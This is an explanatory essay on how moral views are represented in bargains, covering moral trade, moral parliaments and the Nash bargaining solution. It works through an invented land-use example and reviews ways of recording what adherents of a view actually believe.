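# Representing a moral view in a bargain: as its adherents hold it, or idealized

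## What it means to give a moral view a seat in a bargain

A moral view is a more or less connected set of judgments about what is good or right. Utilitarianism is one, and so is the loose mixture of duties and loyalties that most people live by. People with different moral views often have to decide something together, such as a law, a budget or, in the most far-reaching discussions, what humanity should do with the resources of other galaxies. They can fight, vote or bargain. To bargain is to look for an arrangement that each side prefers to what would happen if they failed to agree. Philosophers have studied such bargains as moral trade, as compromise and, when one person is undecided between moral views, as a response to moral uncertainty.

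Giving a moral view a seat in a bargain means giving it some influence over the outcome. Whoever sets up the bargain has to decide which version of the view gets the seat. Suppose some people think fishing is harmless because they believe that fish feel no pain. If that belief is false, the seat could go to the view they hold now or to the one they would hold if they knew the facts. The correction could also go further and remove contradictions in their thinking, or add conclusions they would reach only after years of reflection. Which version makes sense depends on how the bargain works and what it is meant to achieve.

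### Trade between people who disagree about morality

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) introduced the idea of moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Paul gives up a small convenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for his cause, while Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Neither has changed the other's mind, but both think the deal makes the world better.

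Trade can work even between two people who oppose each other. Ord imagines that Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to charity, Rebecca to a gun rights group and Christopher to a gun control group. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. Rebecca and Christopher would both rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they send it there.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future might be, applies the idea to dividing up galaxies. Suppose most people have common-sense ethical views, on which a flourishing civilization in one galaxy already achieves most of the value possible. A smaller group accepts total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, so more galaxies mean more value. The common-sense group could turn the Milky Way into its utopia while the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would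 then get a future very close to the best possible by its own standards, and trade might bring this about even if one group began as a small minority.

The deal depends on the fact that adherents of the common-sense view (the living people who hold it) would gain little from a second galaxy. If both groups valued every extra galaxy as much as the last, they would have much less to trade. Forethought thinks large mutual gains are unlikely between two views that both value resources this way, though it allows for hybrid goods, which serve two views with the same resources. For example, a society whose members are both blissful and wise could satisfy people who care only about pleasure as well as people who care mainly about wisdom. People with similar views can even have less to trade than people with dissimilar ones. Two people who prize worship but disagree about which god to worship may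 have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. So whether a bargain is worth having can depend on small features of a view, and correction or reflection might change those features.

### A parliament inside one person

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true can imagine the same kind of bargain among theories. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a way for such a person to decide, which he had developed with Ord. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, meaning the probability they give to its being true. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone with 10 percent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 percent in egoism might give part of their income to research on threats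 to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and did not think it exactly correct.

The fullest statement comes from Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their delegates vote in the belief that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party is then worth winning over, and a majority has a reason to make concessions. The delegates are mistaken, however, because the option with the most votes always wins. (Real legislators would notice the trick, but imaginary ones need not.)

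Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30 percent in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 percent in one that counts all animals, and 20 percent in a rule against ever eating pork. She would order the pork pie if she followed the theory she finds most likely, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

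In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) connect this imaginary bargaining with trade between real people. In their example, Jane wants to give away her savings and is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which opposes bringing new people into existence. Total utilitarianism favors a fertility charity and anti-natalism a contraception charity. If Jane splits the money between them, the two gifts cancel out. But on both theories, funding malaria nets is better than doing nothing, so representatives of the two theories would send all the money there if they could coordinate. Rebecca and Christopher made the same deal over Oxfam.

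### The Nash solution and the disagreement point

Usually more than one possible agreement would leave every party better off, and the parties need some way to select among them. The standard rule in economics is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a weighted version of it to moral theories. Out of all the available options, the rule selects the one that maximizes this product:

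(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

There are n parties. For party i, uᵢ measures how good an option is by that party's standards, and the disagreement point dᵢ is what the party gets, on the same scale, if no bargain is struck. So uᵢ − dᵢ is what the party gains from the agreement, and the rule considers only options that leave no party below its disagreement point. The exponent wᵢ is the party's weight, and a larger weight moves the outcome closer to what that party prefers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as weights. In a bargain between groups of people, the weights could reflect each group's size or power instead.

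Because the rule multiplies gains, an option that leaves any party with no gain scores zero, and the rule favors options that are fairly good for everyone. Suppose one theory scores three options at 1, 0.7 and 0, while its rival scores them at 0, 0.7 and 1, and both disagreement points are zero. The middle option wins for any weights between 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplication also removes the need for a common unit of moral value. Doubling all the numbers on one party's scale changes the product for every option by the same factor, so the winner stays the same. This is an advantage because there is no agreed method for comparing, say, the wrongness of breaking a religious prohibition with an amount of lost pleasure.

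When the parties are people, there is a fact, though often an uncertain one, about what would happen without agreement, which is the disagreement point. Victoria and Paul, for example, would have gone on as before. Ord remarks that moral uncertainty has no counterpart to this default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt agree that there is no obvious fact of this kind when the parties are theories one person is uncertain between, so someone has to choose a disagreement point. It could be the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory, or the result of doing nothing. The choice matters a good deal because a party that would gain little from agreement has a strong bargaining position.

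This also makes threats possible. In one of Forethought's examples, Alice does not care about animals and Bob does, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Timing also matters. Bargainers of modest means might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, while very rich ones may have only wants that grow with every additional resource.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their approach is inferior to a version of its main rival, which scores each option under each theory, multiplies the scores by the credences and adds them up. One reason is that the Nash rule gives different answers depending on how many decisions the parties take together. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction.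 She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. If she takes the decisions separately, the rule recommends flipping a coin for each. If she takes them together, it tends to favor letting the two die and spending the money on extinction risk, because each theory then prevails on the issue where more is at stake by its own standards. This is awkward as advice to one person, since how Jenny groups her decisions is arbitrary, but it gives rival groups a reason to negotiate many issues at once.

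### What could fill the seat

The formula needs a value of uᵢ for every option. Philosophers' theories can come close to supplying these values. Total utilitarianism, for example, ranks all outcomes by a single principle. But an actual utilitarian may keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good, put her own children first, and have no opinion about how to divide galaxies. Her moral view includes all of this, so it differs from the theory. It also differs from her, because she, unlike the view, has a stake in how others treat her and can sign an agreement or walk away from one.

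Work on moral uncertainty can ignore these differences without much harm. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory ranks gambles consistently, though they concede that some do not. Kaczmarek and colleagues ask what the philosophers Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan themselves would do if their theories of animal ethics clashed in an emergency, and use the answer to work out how representatives of the two theories should behave. Philosophers who have published detailed theories may match those theories closely enough for this to work, but most adherents of most views do not match theirs that closely.

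Two of the three candidates for the seat are the view as held and an idealized view. The view as held is the one its adherents have now, with its errors and gaps. An idealized view is the one they would have under better conditions, such as more information or longer reflection. "Better" can be interpreted in many ways. Forethought lists some of the choices involved: how much weight first intuitions get against simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from the starting point a person is willing to let the process go. Two careful people could idealize the same view and end up with different results.

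The remaining candidate is an unheld view, a moral view that no living person holds. Idealized views may also be held by no one, but they begin from what living adherents think, and an unheld view need not. Whether unheld views deserve attention depends partly on how close people already are to the moral truth, if there is one. Ord grants that trades could make things worse according to a correct view that nobody holds, but finds this unlikely because people's views probably cluster near the truth. Forethought is less hopeful, arguing that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. It is also unclear where an unheld view's weight would come from, since it has no adherents to count.

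### What the seat is for

One reason to give a view a seat is that it might be true. This is the thinking behind the moral parliament, where the number of delegates a theory gets depends on our credence in it. If the aim is to act well despite not knowing which view is correct, it seems sensible to remove a view's plain mistakes before the bargaining starts. If Paul had dismissed animals only because he believed that they cannot suffer, his view as held would be poor evidence that they do not matter. The same reasoning gives no special protection to views that have adherents, because a view can be true without anyone believing it. But idealizing a view involves further choices, and each can introduce a new mistake.

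Another reason to give a moral view a seat is that the people who hold it deserve fair treatment. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt 2024) compares two traditions. Theorists of moral uncertainty mostly hold that a person should take all plausible moral positions into account. Defenders of public justification hold that the state may enforce a law only when it can be justified to all reasonable people. Public justification concerns what a government owes to citizens who disagree, and a citizen can have a claim to justification whether or not anyone else finds her view likely to be true. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that moral uncertainty supports public justification only as a principle that high moral stakes can override.

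Fairness seems to favor representing a view as its adherents hold it, since Paul could reasonably complain if others negotiated on behalf of an improved Paul whom he does not recognize. Forethought suspects that many people would regard their idealized selves as "undesirably alien". But restricting the bargain to reasonable people already filters which views count, and someone who had the facts wrong might feel better respected by a bargain that reflected what she would think once she learned this. If no one holds a view, it has no adherents who could be treated unfairly.

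Parties can also give a moral view a seat simply to gain from cooperation, even if they see no merit in its aims. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even at the cost of most wild habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning everything, which it values at 100, or losing everything, which it values at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. If they agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, each side might get 60 for certain.

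In a bargain, the version of a view that matters is the one that guides what people will actually do. A perfectly informed and reflective Paul might decide that animals matter, and Victoria would not need to pay him to stop eating meat, but without payment the actual Paul would go on eating it. A view that nobody holds is even less use in a bargain, because there is nobody to keep its side of the deal. Idealization could also shrink the gains from trade. Forethought thinks that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might make people much more likely to adopt views on which every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, and people with such views have less to gain from trading with each other. The case for using views as people hold them is weaker in bargains meant to last. Tomasik points out that the present distribution of opinion need not match the future distribution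 of power, so a shrewd negotiator would also consider what the other side is likely to believe later.

The purposes can conflict sharply. In Tomasik's account, each side's share in a compromise is set by its chance of winning a fight. He accepts that this offends common intuitions about fairness and democracy, and sees no way around it. He imagines a farmer, Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and does not want his mind changed. Joe would get almost nothing from a compromise, because the opponents of slavery are so much stronger. If the balance of power were reversed, the same rule would give Joe's side nearly everything, even though his view would be no more likely to be true and the people he wanted to enslave would have the same claim to fair treatment.

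## How the choice of version changes the bargain: a worked example

In this invented example, two moral views bargain over a stretch of empty land. Adherents of the nature view, N, want ecosystems left alone. Adherents of the welfare view, W, care about the wellbeing of people and animals and think that most wild animals have bad lives. The land can stay wild, become managed habitat where rangers treat disease and prevent starvation, or be settled, and the parties can divide it among these uses in any proportions.

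The numbers in this example are made up. W values wild land at 0, managed land at 0.6 and settled land at 1. If the parties fail to agree, a long dispute ruins the land. Ruined land is worth 0 on every version of either view, so the disagreement point is 0. A view's score for a division of the land is the average of its values, weighted by the share of land in each use. This is a simplification, since someone who wants wolves in a forest may value half of it at much less than half the value of the whole. The two seats have equal weight, so the Nash rule selects the division with the highest product of the two scores.

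### The view as held, and one corrected fact

**Case 1.** N as held is the opposite of W. It values wild land at 1, managed land at 0.6 and settled land at 0. The main options compare as follows, with N's score first:

- All wild: 1 × 0 = 0
- All settled: 0 × 1 = 0
- Half wild, half settled: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- All managed: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Small departures from managing all the land lower the product. If a tenth of the land stays wild and the rest is managed, the product falls from 0.36 to 0.64 × 0.54, or about 0.35. Settling a tenth instead gives the same figure. So the bargain is to manage all the land, and each view scores 0.6.

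**Case 2.** Now suppose N's adherents wrongly believed that management drives out rare birds. With only this error corrected, N values managed land at 0.8. Managing all the land now gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Keeping a tenth wild gives about 0.44 and settling a tenth gives about 0.46, so all the land is still managed. N's adherents get the same land as before, and will like it better than they expected once they learn about the birds. Any value N puts on managed land from 0.5 to 1 leads to the same result, as long as its other two values stay the same.

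### An idealizer from the other side

**Case 3.** Someone sympathetic to W now idealizes N fully. The idealizer reasons that if N's adherents thought hard enough about starvation and parasites, they would stop wanting wild land and would mind settlement much less. The idealized N values wild land at 0, managed land at 1 and settled land at 0.8. The products are:

- All managed: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- Half managed, half settled: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
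- All settled: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

All the land is settled. W scores 1, the highest possible score, and the idealized N scores 0.8. N as held scores 0, so by their own standards its actual adherents do no better than if the talks had collapsed. This kind of drift toward the idealizer's own view is motivated idealization, and it can happen even when the idealizer sincerely believes every step.

A smaller edit than the one in case 3 can also change the outcome. Suppose the idealizer leaves N's values for wild and managed land at 1 and 0.6 and only raises the value of settled land from 0 to 0.5. Managing all the land still gives a product of 0.36, but settling all of it now gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and no mixture gives more. The land is therefore settled, but N's seat still ranks wild land first, managed land second and settled land last, so an adherent who checked only the ranking would find nothing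 wrong.

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* how stretching some parts of a party's scale more than others can move the Nash solution, even when the party's order of preference stays the same. In their example, two agents pull toward opposite ends of a line and the solution lies at the midpoint. Squaring one agent's costs moves the solution away from the midpoint, although that agent still wants to go in the same direction. They note that such distortions can come from deliberate exaggeration or from an honest attempt to turn people's comparisons into numbers. Anyone who idealizes a view has to make that conversion for a view that perhaps nobody holds yet.

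### Sharing the seat between two versions

**Case 4.** A cautious organizer might distrust the idealizer without being sure that N as held is the right version either, especially since careful reflection may end in more than one place. One compromise is to give each version half of N's seat and average their values. Averaging the values in cases 1 and 3 gives 0.5 for wild land, 0.8 for managed land and 0.4 for settled land. The products are now very close:

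- All managed: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Three quarters managed, one quarter settled: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- Half managed, half settled: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The middle option wins, and both seats score 0.7. The two versions of N share a seat equally but don't benefit equally. N as held scores 0.45, down from 0.6 in case 1, while the idealized N scores 0.95.

Averaging also assumes that a point on one version's scale is worth as much as a point on the other's, and nothing in the example justifies this. Doubling the idealized version's scores to 0, 2 and 1.6 would not change its preferences, but the averages would become 0.5, 1.3 and 0.8. The rule would then settle 55 percent of the land instead of 25 percent, and N as held would score 0.27.

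The same difficulty affects comparisons between moral theories. Newberry and Ord describe one attempted solution, which is to put every theory's best option at the same level and every theory's worst option at the same level. The two versions of N already meet this condition, since both run from 0 to 1. Another is to give the theories' scores equal variance, so that they are equally spread out. That would settle about 23 percent of the land. The two methods nearly agree here, but Newberry and Ord warn that normalizing can conflict with principles of decision theory.

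The organizer can avoid the comparison by letting the two versions bargain separately. W could keep a weight of one half while each version of N gets one quarter, and the weighted Nash rule then maximizes:

(N as held)^¼ × (idealized N)^¼ × (W)^½

Now about 93 percent of the land is managed and 7 percent is settled. N as held scores about 0.56, the idealized N about 0.99 and W about 0.63. Doubling one version's numbers no longer has any effect. Splitting a seat doesn't gain anyone influence either, because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, two identical copies of a theory, each with half the weight, together have the same influence as the original.

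Separate seats protect N as held because a score of 0 for any party makes the whole product 0. This protection may be too strong, since even a version with very little weight can rule out any outcome it values at 0, whether it is a sensible or a foolish reading of the view.

### The mirror case

**Case 5.** N is represented as held, and someone who loves nature idealizes W. The idealizer supposes that people who spent enough time in wild places would see that life there is better than they had assumed. The idealized W values wild land at 0.8, managed land at 1 and settled land at 0. The product of the two views' values is 0 × 0 = 0 if all the land is settled, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if it is all managed, and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 if it is all wild. All the land stays wild. N scores 1, the idealized W scores 0.8, and W as held scores 0.

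The table lists values in the order wild, managed, settled, and scores with N first.

| Case | N's seat | W's seat | Use of the land | Scores of the seats | Scores of the views as held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both as held | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.6, 1 | All managed | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 2. One error in N corrected | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.6, 1 | All managed | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 3. N idealized by a welfare sympathizer | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 1 | All settled | 0.8, 1 | 0, 1 |
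| 4. N's seat shared by versions 1 and 3 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 75% managed, 25% settled | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.45, 0.7 |
| 5. W idealized by a nature lover | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0 | All wild | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

### Where the unfairness comes from

All five cases use the same bargaining rule, and it is fair in each of them in the sense economists usually mean. Nash derived his solution from four conditions, which Gupta and colleagues set out. The outcome should be efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for everyone. It should not depend on which party is listed first, and it should not change when a party's scale is stretched evenly or shifted. Removing options that were not chosen should not change it either.

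Case 3 meets all four conditions. W already has its maximum, so no other division would be better for both seats. Case 5, with mirrored inputs, gives the mirrored result. Doubling either seat's numbers would change nothing. The last condition also holds, because the parties could remove wild land from the options before they start and still settle everything. For the two seats, wild land is an irrelevant alternative, although it is the first choice of everyone who actually holds N.

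Replacing the rule would help only a little, because the problem lies mainly in the scores it is given. Gupta and colleagues note that none of the four conditions is universally accepted, and that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a well-known rival, drops the last one. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. In case 1 this again means managing all the land. In case 3 it means settling two thirds and managing the rest, which gives N as held a score of 0.2, better than 0 but far below 0.6.

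Economists have studied a related problem, in which parties misstate their own values. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that a party can sometimes gain by misreporting under the Nash rule, even when every score must be either 0 or 1. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, observes that rules with attractive properties under truthful reporting may not even be efficient once people manipulate them. He also cites earlier work showing that, under the Nash rule, a party does better by appearing less satisfied with middling outcomes than it is.

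N's adherents could misreport their own view in case 1. If they claimed to value managed land at only 0.45, about 9 percent of the land would stay wild and N's real score would be about 0.64 instead of 0.6. If they claimed 0.3, the rule would assign no managed land and split everything evenly between wild and settled, and N's real score would fall to 0.5. So misreporting one's own view brings modest gains here and can lower one's score, while rewriting the other side's view raises W's score from 0.6 to 1.

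When everyone can shade their own reports, the distortions may partly offset one another. Kıbrıs shows that, in some economies, a competitive market could have produced certain outcomes of such a game from the parties' true preferences. In case 3, by contrast, only one side's values have been altered, and the people who hold them are not at the table to object.

### Agreement that comes too easily

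In case 1 each seat gets 60 percent of the most it could have had. In case 3 W gets 100 percent and the idealized N gets 80 percent, so the negotiations would be short and friendly. The idealizer may have created this common ground, though an organizer might take the result as evidence that idealization revealed it.

Gregory Lewis's essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* opens with a dialogue in which Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. This would be a remarkable coincidence, since what is best for one purpose is usually not best for another, and it seems more likely that Oliver just loves opera. A welfare sympathizer who finds that nature lovers would, on reflection, be nearly as happy with towns has reached a similarly convenient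 conclusion, and there is similar reason to be wary of it.

Not all agreement deserves this suspicion. In case 1 the parties agree on managed land, which is nobody's first choice, and it is not surprising that two opposed views share a tolerable second choice. Agreement is more suspicious when the outcome is one side's first choice and the other side's view accepts it only after being idealized. Even then the agreement could be genuine. If N's adherents opposed settlement only because they thought it would wipe out a species found nowhere else, and the species in fact thrives in towns, correcting that mistake might bring the two views together without bias.

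Even complete agreement between the seats can be a poor guide to what living people would get. Suppose each side's sympathizers idealize the other, so that N's seat holds 0, 1, 0.8 and W's holds 0.8, 1, 0. Managed land is now both seats' first choice, and each seat scores 1. The actual adherents still score 0.6 each, as in case 1.

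## Recording a view as its adherents hold it

The values in the land example are made up. In a real bargain, someone would have to find out what nature lovers actually think and write it down in a form that a bargaining rule can use. That person would first have to decide whose opinions to collect.

### Who counts as an adherent

The Catholic position on contraception shows how much can depend on this choice. In *Humanae Vitae*, a letter to the whole church, Paul VI (1968) ruled out any act intended to prevent conception. Couples with good reason to space their children could do so only by abstaining from sex on fertile days. A commission that included married couples had studied the question for him, but he did not accept its conclusions as final, partly because some of its reasoning departed from established doctrine. He added that no Catholic could deny the church's authority to interpret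 the moral law.

In a February 2025 survey of 1,787 US Catholics, 84 percent said that the church should allow birth control, including 72 percent of those who attend Mass weekly and 90 percent of the rest (Pew Research Center, *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’*, 2025). Most Catholics in six Latin American countries agree, according to an earlier Pew survey reported by The Washington Times (2024). So the recorder will write down a ban on birth control after asking the church's official teachers, but something close to permission after asking people who call themselves Catholic.

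Even "people who call themselves Catholic" can mean several things. In Pew Research Center's *47% of U.S. Adults Have a Personal or Family Connection to Catholicism* (2025), 20 percent of US adults give Catholicism as their religion. Another 9 percent are "cultural Catholics", who consider themselves Catholic in some way aside from religion. Most cultural Catholics seldom or never go to Mass, but 23 percent of them mentioned beliefs, teachings or values they like or share when Pew asked in what way they were Catholic.

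The church has its own rule about whose sense of the faith counts. In a study published by the Vatican (2014), the International Theological Commission wrote that formal membership "is not enough". A person must also take an active part in the life of the church, which presumes accepting its teaching on faith and morals. This may suit a church that is trying to discern the truth, and the theologians warn against confusing the sense of the faith with majority opinion. But the rule is circular as a way to find out what Catholics think, since it tends to exclude people who reject the ban on contraception. Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026) quotes the Catholic ethicist Joseph Meaney, who objects to measuring ethics by polls because "what is right is not necessarily popular". He has a point about ethics, but the recorder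 is only trying to learn what people believe.

The recorder could also ignore membership and look for anyone who shares the judgment. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), 8 percent of all US adults call using contraceptives morally wrong. The share of all adults who call it morally unacceptable is 11 percent in Poland and Mexico and 18 percent in Brazil. Catholics who did not say that the church should allow birth control are about 3 percent of US adults (16 percent of the 20 percent who are Catholic). So unless many Catholics think contraception is wrong and still want the church to allow it, most Americans who share Paul VI's judgment are not Catholics.

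An adherent is someone who holds a view, so the best way to identify adherents is to look for people who share the judgment. The ban and the permissive position are then two moral views, and each can have a seat weighted by how many people hold it. Membership is only a convenient way to find some of those people. Some Catholics, however, may have no firm opinion about contraception and simply trust the church to decide. In the 2025 survey, 37 percent said that the church should stick to its traditional teachings even if it gets smaller. Those among them who defer to the pope arguably hold his view, even if they could not explain it.

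### Sorting statements

The recorder could send the adherents a questionnaire, but the answers would depend on its wording. *How highly religious Americans view evolution depends on how they're asked* (Funk, 2019) gives one example. Pew also acknowledges that its question about "birth control" did not separate the pill from abstaining on fertile days, which the church permits. Asking whether the church should allow something also differs from asking whether it is wrong. And a questionnaire can only detect the views its designer thought to ask about.

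Q-methodology, a technique for mapping points of view, leaves more of the work to the respondents. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers collect several hundred statements about an issue from sources such as discussion groups, letters to newspapers, talk radio and speeches.
2. They select 35 to 60 of them. The selection should cover what people think exists, who can act, what motivates them, how they relate to one another and what metaphors they use. A British study of local sustainability used 36 statements, including "We all have to take responsibility for environmental problems."
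3. Each participant sorts the statements into categories that run from "most agree" to "most disagree".
4. Researchers run a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that reduces many sorts to a few patterns that groups of participants share.
5. They calculate each participant's loading on each pattern, which is the correlation between the participant's own sort and the shared one.

An invented example shows what the method compares. Three people sort five statements about land, each using every score from 2 (most agree) to −2 (most disagree) once.

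| Statement | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should leave wild places alone | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| A forest has value even if nobody visits it | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Rangers usually know best | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starving animals need our help | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Land is there to be used | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Because everyone uses the same scores, the correlation between two people is the sum of the products of their scores, divided by 10. For Anna and Ben this is (2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 10 = 0.9. Carla's correlation is −0.9 with Anna and −0.8 with Ben. A factor analysis would find one pattern that Anna and Ben share, with Carla at the opposite end. The analysis compares whole rankings, so it groups Anna and Ben together although they disagree about which statement matters most.

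Dryzek and Niemeyer illustrate the method with a study of Russia in the late 1990s, which found three patterns: commitment to democracy despite its recent disasters, regret at the end of the Soviet Union, and hope for economic growth under a disciplined autocracy. A public relations manager came closest to the democratic pattern, with a loading of 70, where 100 would be perfect agreement. A nationalist teacher came closest to the pattern of Soviet regret, with 59, and a student and a construction worker came closest to the autocratic one, with 60 each. Since even the closest matches differed noticeably from the patterns, a view recorded in this way is a composite that perhaps no one holds exactly.

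The method can find a view using only a few participants, but the recorder still needs a survey before any bargaining to learn how many people hold that view. A ranking of statements also doesn't supply values for wild, managed and settled land, so the recorder would have to ask Anna how much managed land she would accept in exchange for losing some of the wild land.

### Representing discourses instead of persons

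Dryzek and Niemeyer, two political scientists, propose using such methods to choose the members of a Chamber of Discourses, a political assembly that would represent discourses rather than persons. They define a discourse as a shared way of making sense of an issue, including assumptions about what exists, who can act and why. This is broader than a moral view. The market liberal discourse, for example, treats administrators as purely self-interested, which is a factual claim. The chamber could be a small panel of 15 to 20 citizens, chosen because their views closely match the relevant discourses, or a larger body like the upper house of a parliament.

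One reason for this design is that people are often divided. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for another because the first might cut her job. Her vote reflects only one of these concerns, but a chamber of discourses could represent both. Another reason is that good decisions need criticism from every direction, however few people support it. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction most members already lean, so Dryzek and Niemeyer think allocating seats in proportion to numbers is unnecessary and can do harm. They also think the idea suits international bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which have no electorate of their own.

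Ignoring how many people hold a view is harder to justify in a bargain than in the chamber. The chamber exists mainly to deliberate, and the quality of an argument doesn't depend on how many people make it. But if a bargain divides land or money and every discourse has equal weight, a view with ten adherents has as much influence as one with ten million. Dryzek and Niemeyer also refuse to give any representative a veto over decisions that affect their discourse, whereas the Nash rule gives every seat something close to a veto.

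Dryzek and Niemeyer worry that their method of choosing representatives for discourses could empower "an unaccountable social scientific elite". To reduce the danger, they suggest taking the statements used in the research from ordinary political language, letting citizens help with the research, and asking the chosen representatives whether a plain summary of the discourse describes them. The people whose views align most strongly with a discourse could also select their own representative. A representative may change her mind, but she has to justify the change in terms that make sense within the discourse. Dryzek and Niemeyer think environmentalists may fail this test if they switch from defending nature's intrinsic value to praising its economic benefits.

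### Encoding a worldview as weights

Researchers can also write the views down themselves. The research organization Rethink Priorities, which wants to help donors decide under moral uncertainty, built a computer simulation called the *Moral Parliament Tool*. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues adapt it to public health decisions in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. They define six worldviews for hypothetical participants, each a set of weights on six dimensions, such as the age of the people helped. A weight of 1 means that the worldview fully values that kind of benefit. Users can choose a preset worldview or build their own.

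One preset is the Rule of Rescue, which gives priority to people in the most immediate danger. The table shows its weights. The last two columns apply them to two responses to COVID-19: supplying hospitals with antiviral drugs and searching for a better vaccine.

| Dimension | Rule of Rescue weights | Antivirals | Vaccine research |
|---|---|---|---|
| How badly off the recipients are | worst-off 1%: 1; next 9%: 0.4; everyone else: 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
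| Time of the benefits | present: 1; future: 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Type of change | incremental: 0.9; systemic: 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Age of recipients | children: 1; adults: 0.4; elderly: 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Saving or improving lives | saving: 1; improving: 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Autonomy or wellbeing | autonomy: 0; wellbeing: 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each figure in the last two columns is a weighted sum. Clatterbuck and colleagues assume that 10 percent of the benefits of antivirals go to children, 20 percent to adults and 70 percent to the elderly, so the figure for age is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.6. Antivirals score at least as high as vaccine research on every dimension, and they rank highest of the five COVID projects under the Rule of Rescue.

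Once researchers have encoded a worldview, they can apply it to new problems without asking anyone again. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the same six worldviews for COVID, maternal health and global health. But the encoding may contain assumptions that adherents would not accept. Their utilitarian worldview gives a weight of 1 to benefits for adults, 0.42 to benefits for children and 0.13 to benefits for the elderly. Mainly because of these weights, it favors vaccine research over antivirals. A utilitarian who thinks that wellbeing counts the same at any age might not recognize this as her view.

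The tool also adds up benefits, which suits some views better than others. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that many worldviews contain absolute prohibitions, and that treating these as deductions from a score misrepresents them. Paul VI, for example, held that no good purpose, however serious, could justify contraception. If a recorder gives contraception a large negative number, a large enough benefit could outweigh it, which his view rules out.

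Participants could choose between pairs of options and let software infer their weights, instead of specifying the weights themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues on distributing donated food, in which models built this way predicted people's later choices better than models those people had specified themselves. The participants also preferred the inferred models. So adherents may not be the best people to write down their own view, though the study suggests they can recognize a good description of it.

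### What the record will lack

Any record will have gaps where adherents have never considered a question. Someone who loves wilderness may have no opinion about managed habitat, but the Nash rule requires a number for it. Entering zero would wrongly record her as thinking it worthless. Asking her now may produce an opinion she did not have before. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that some discourses take shape only when researchers interview people about them, and they regard sorting statements as itself a form of reflection. Some gaps are harmless, however, because a wide range of values can lead to the same bargain, as with managed land in the land example. So the recorder can try a range of numbers and ask adherents only when the choice affects the outcome.

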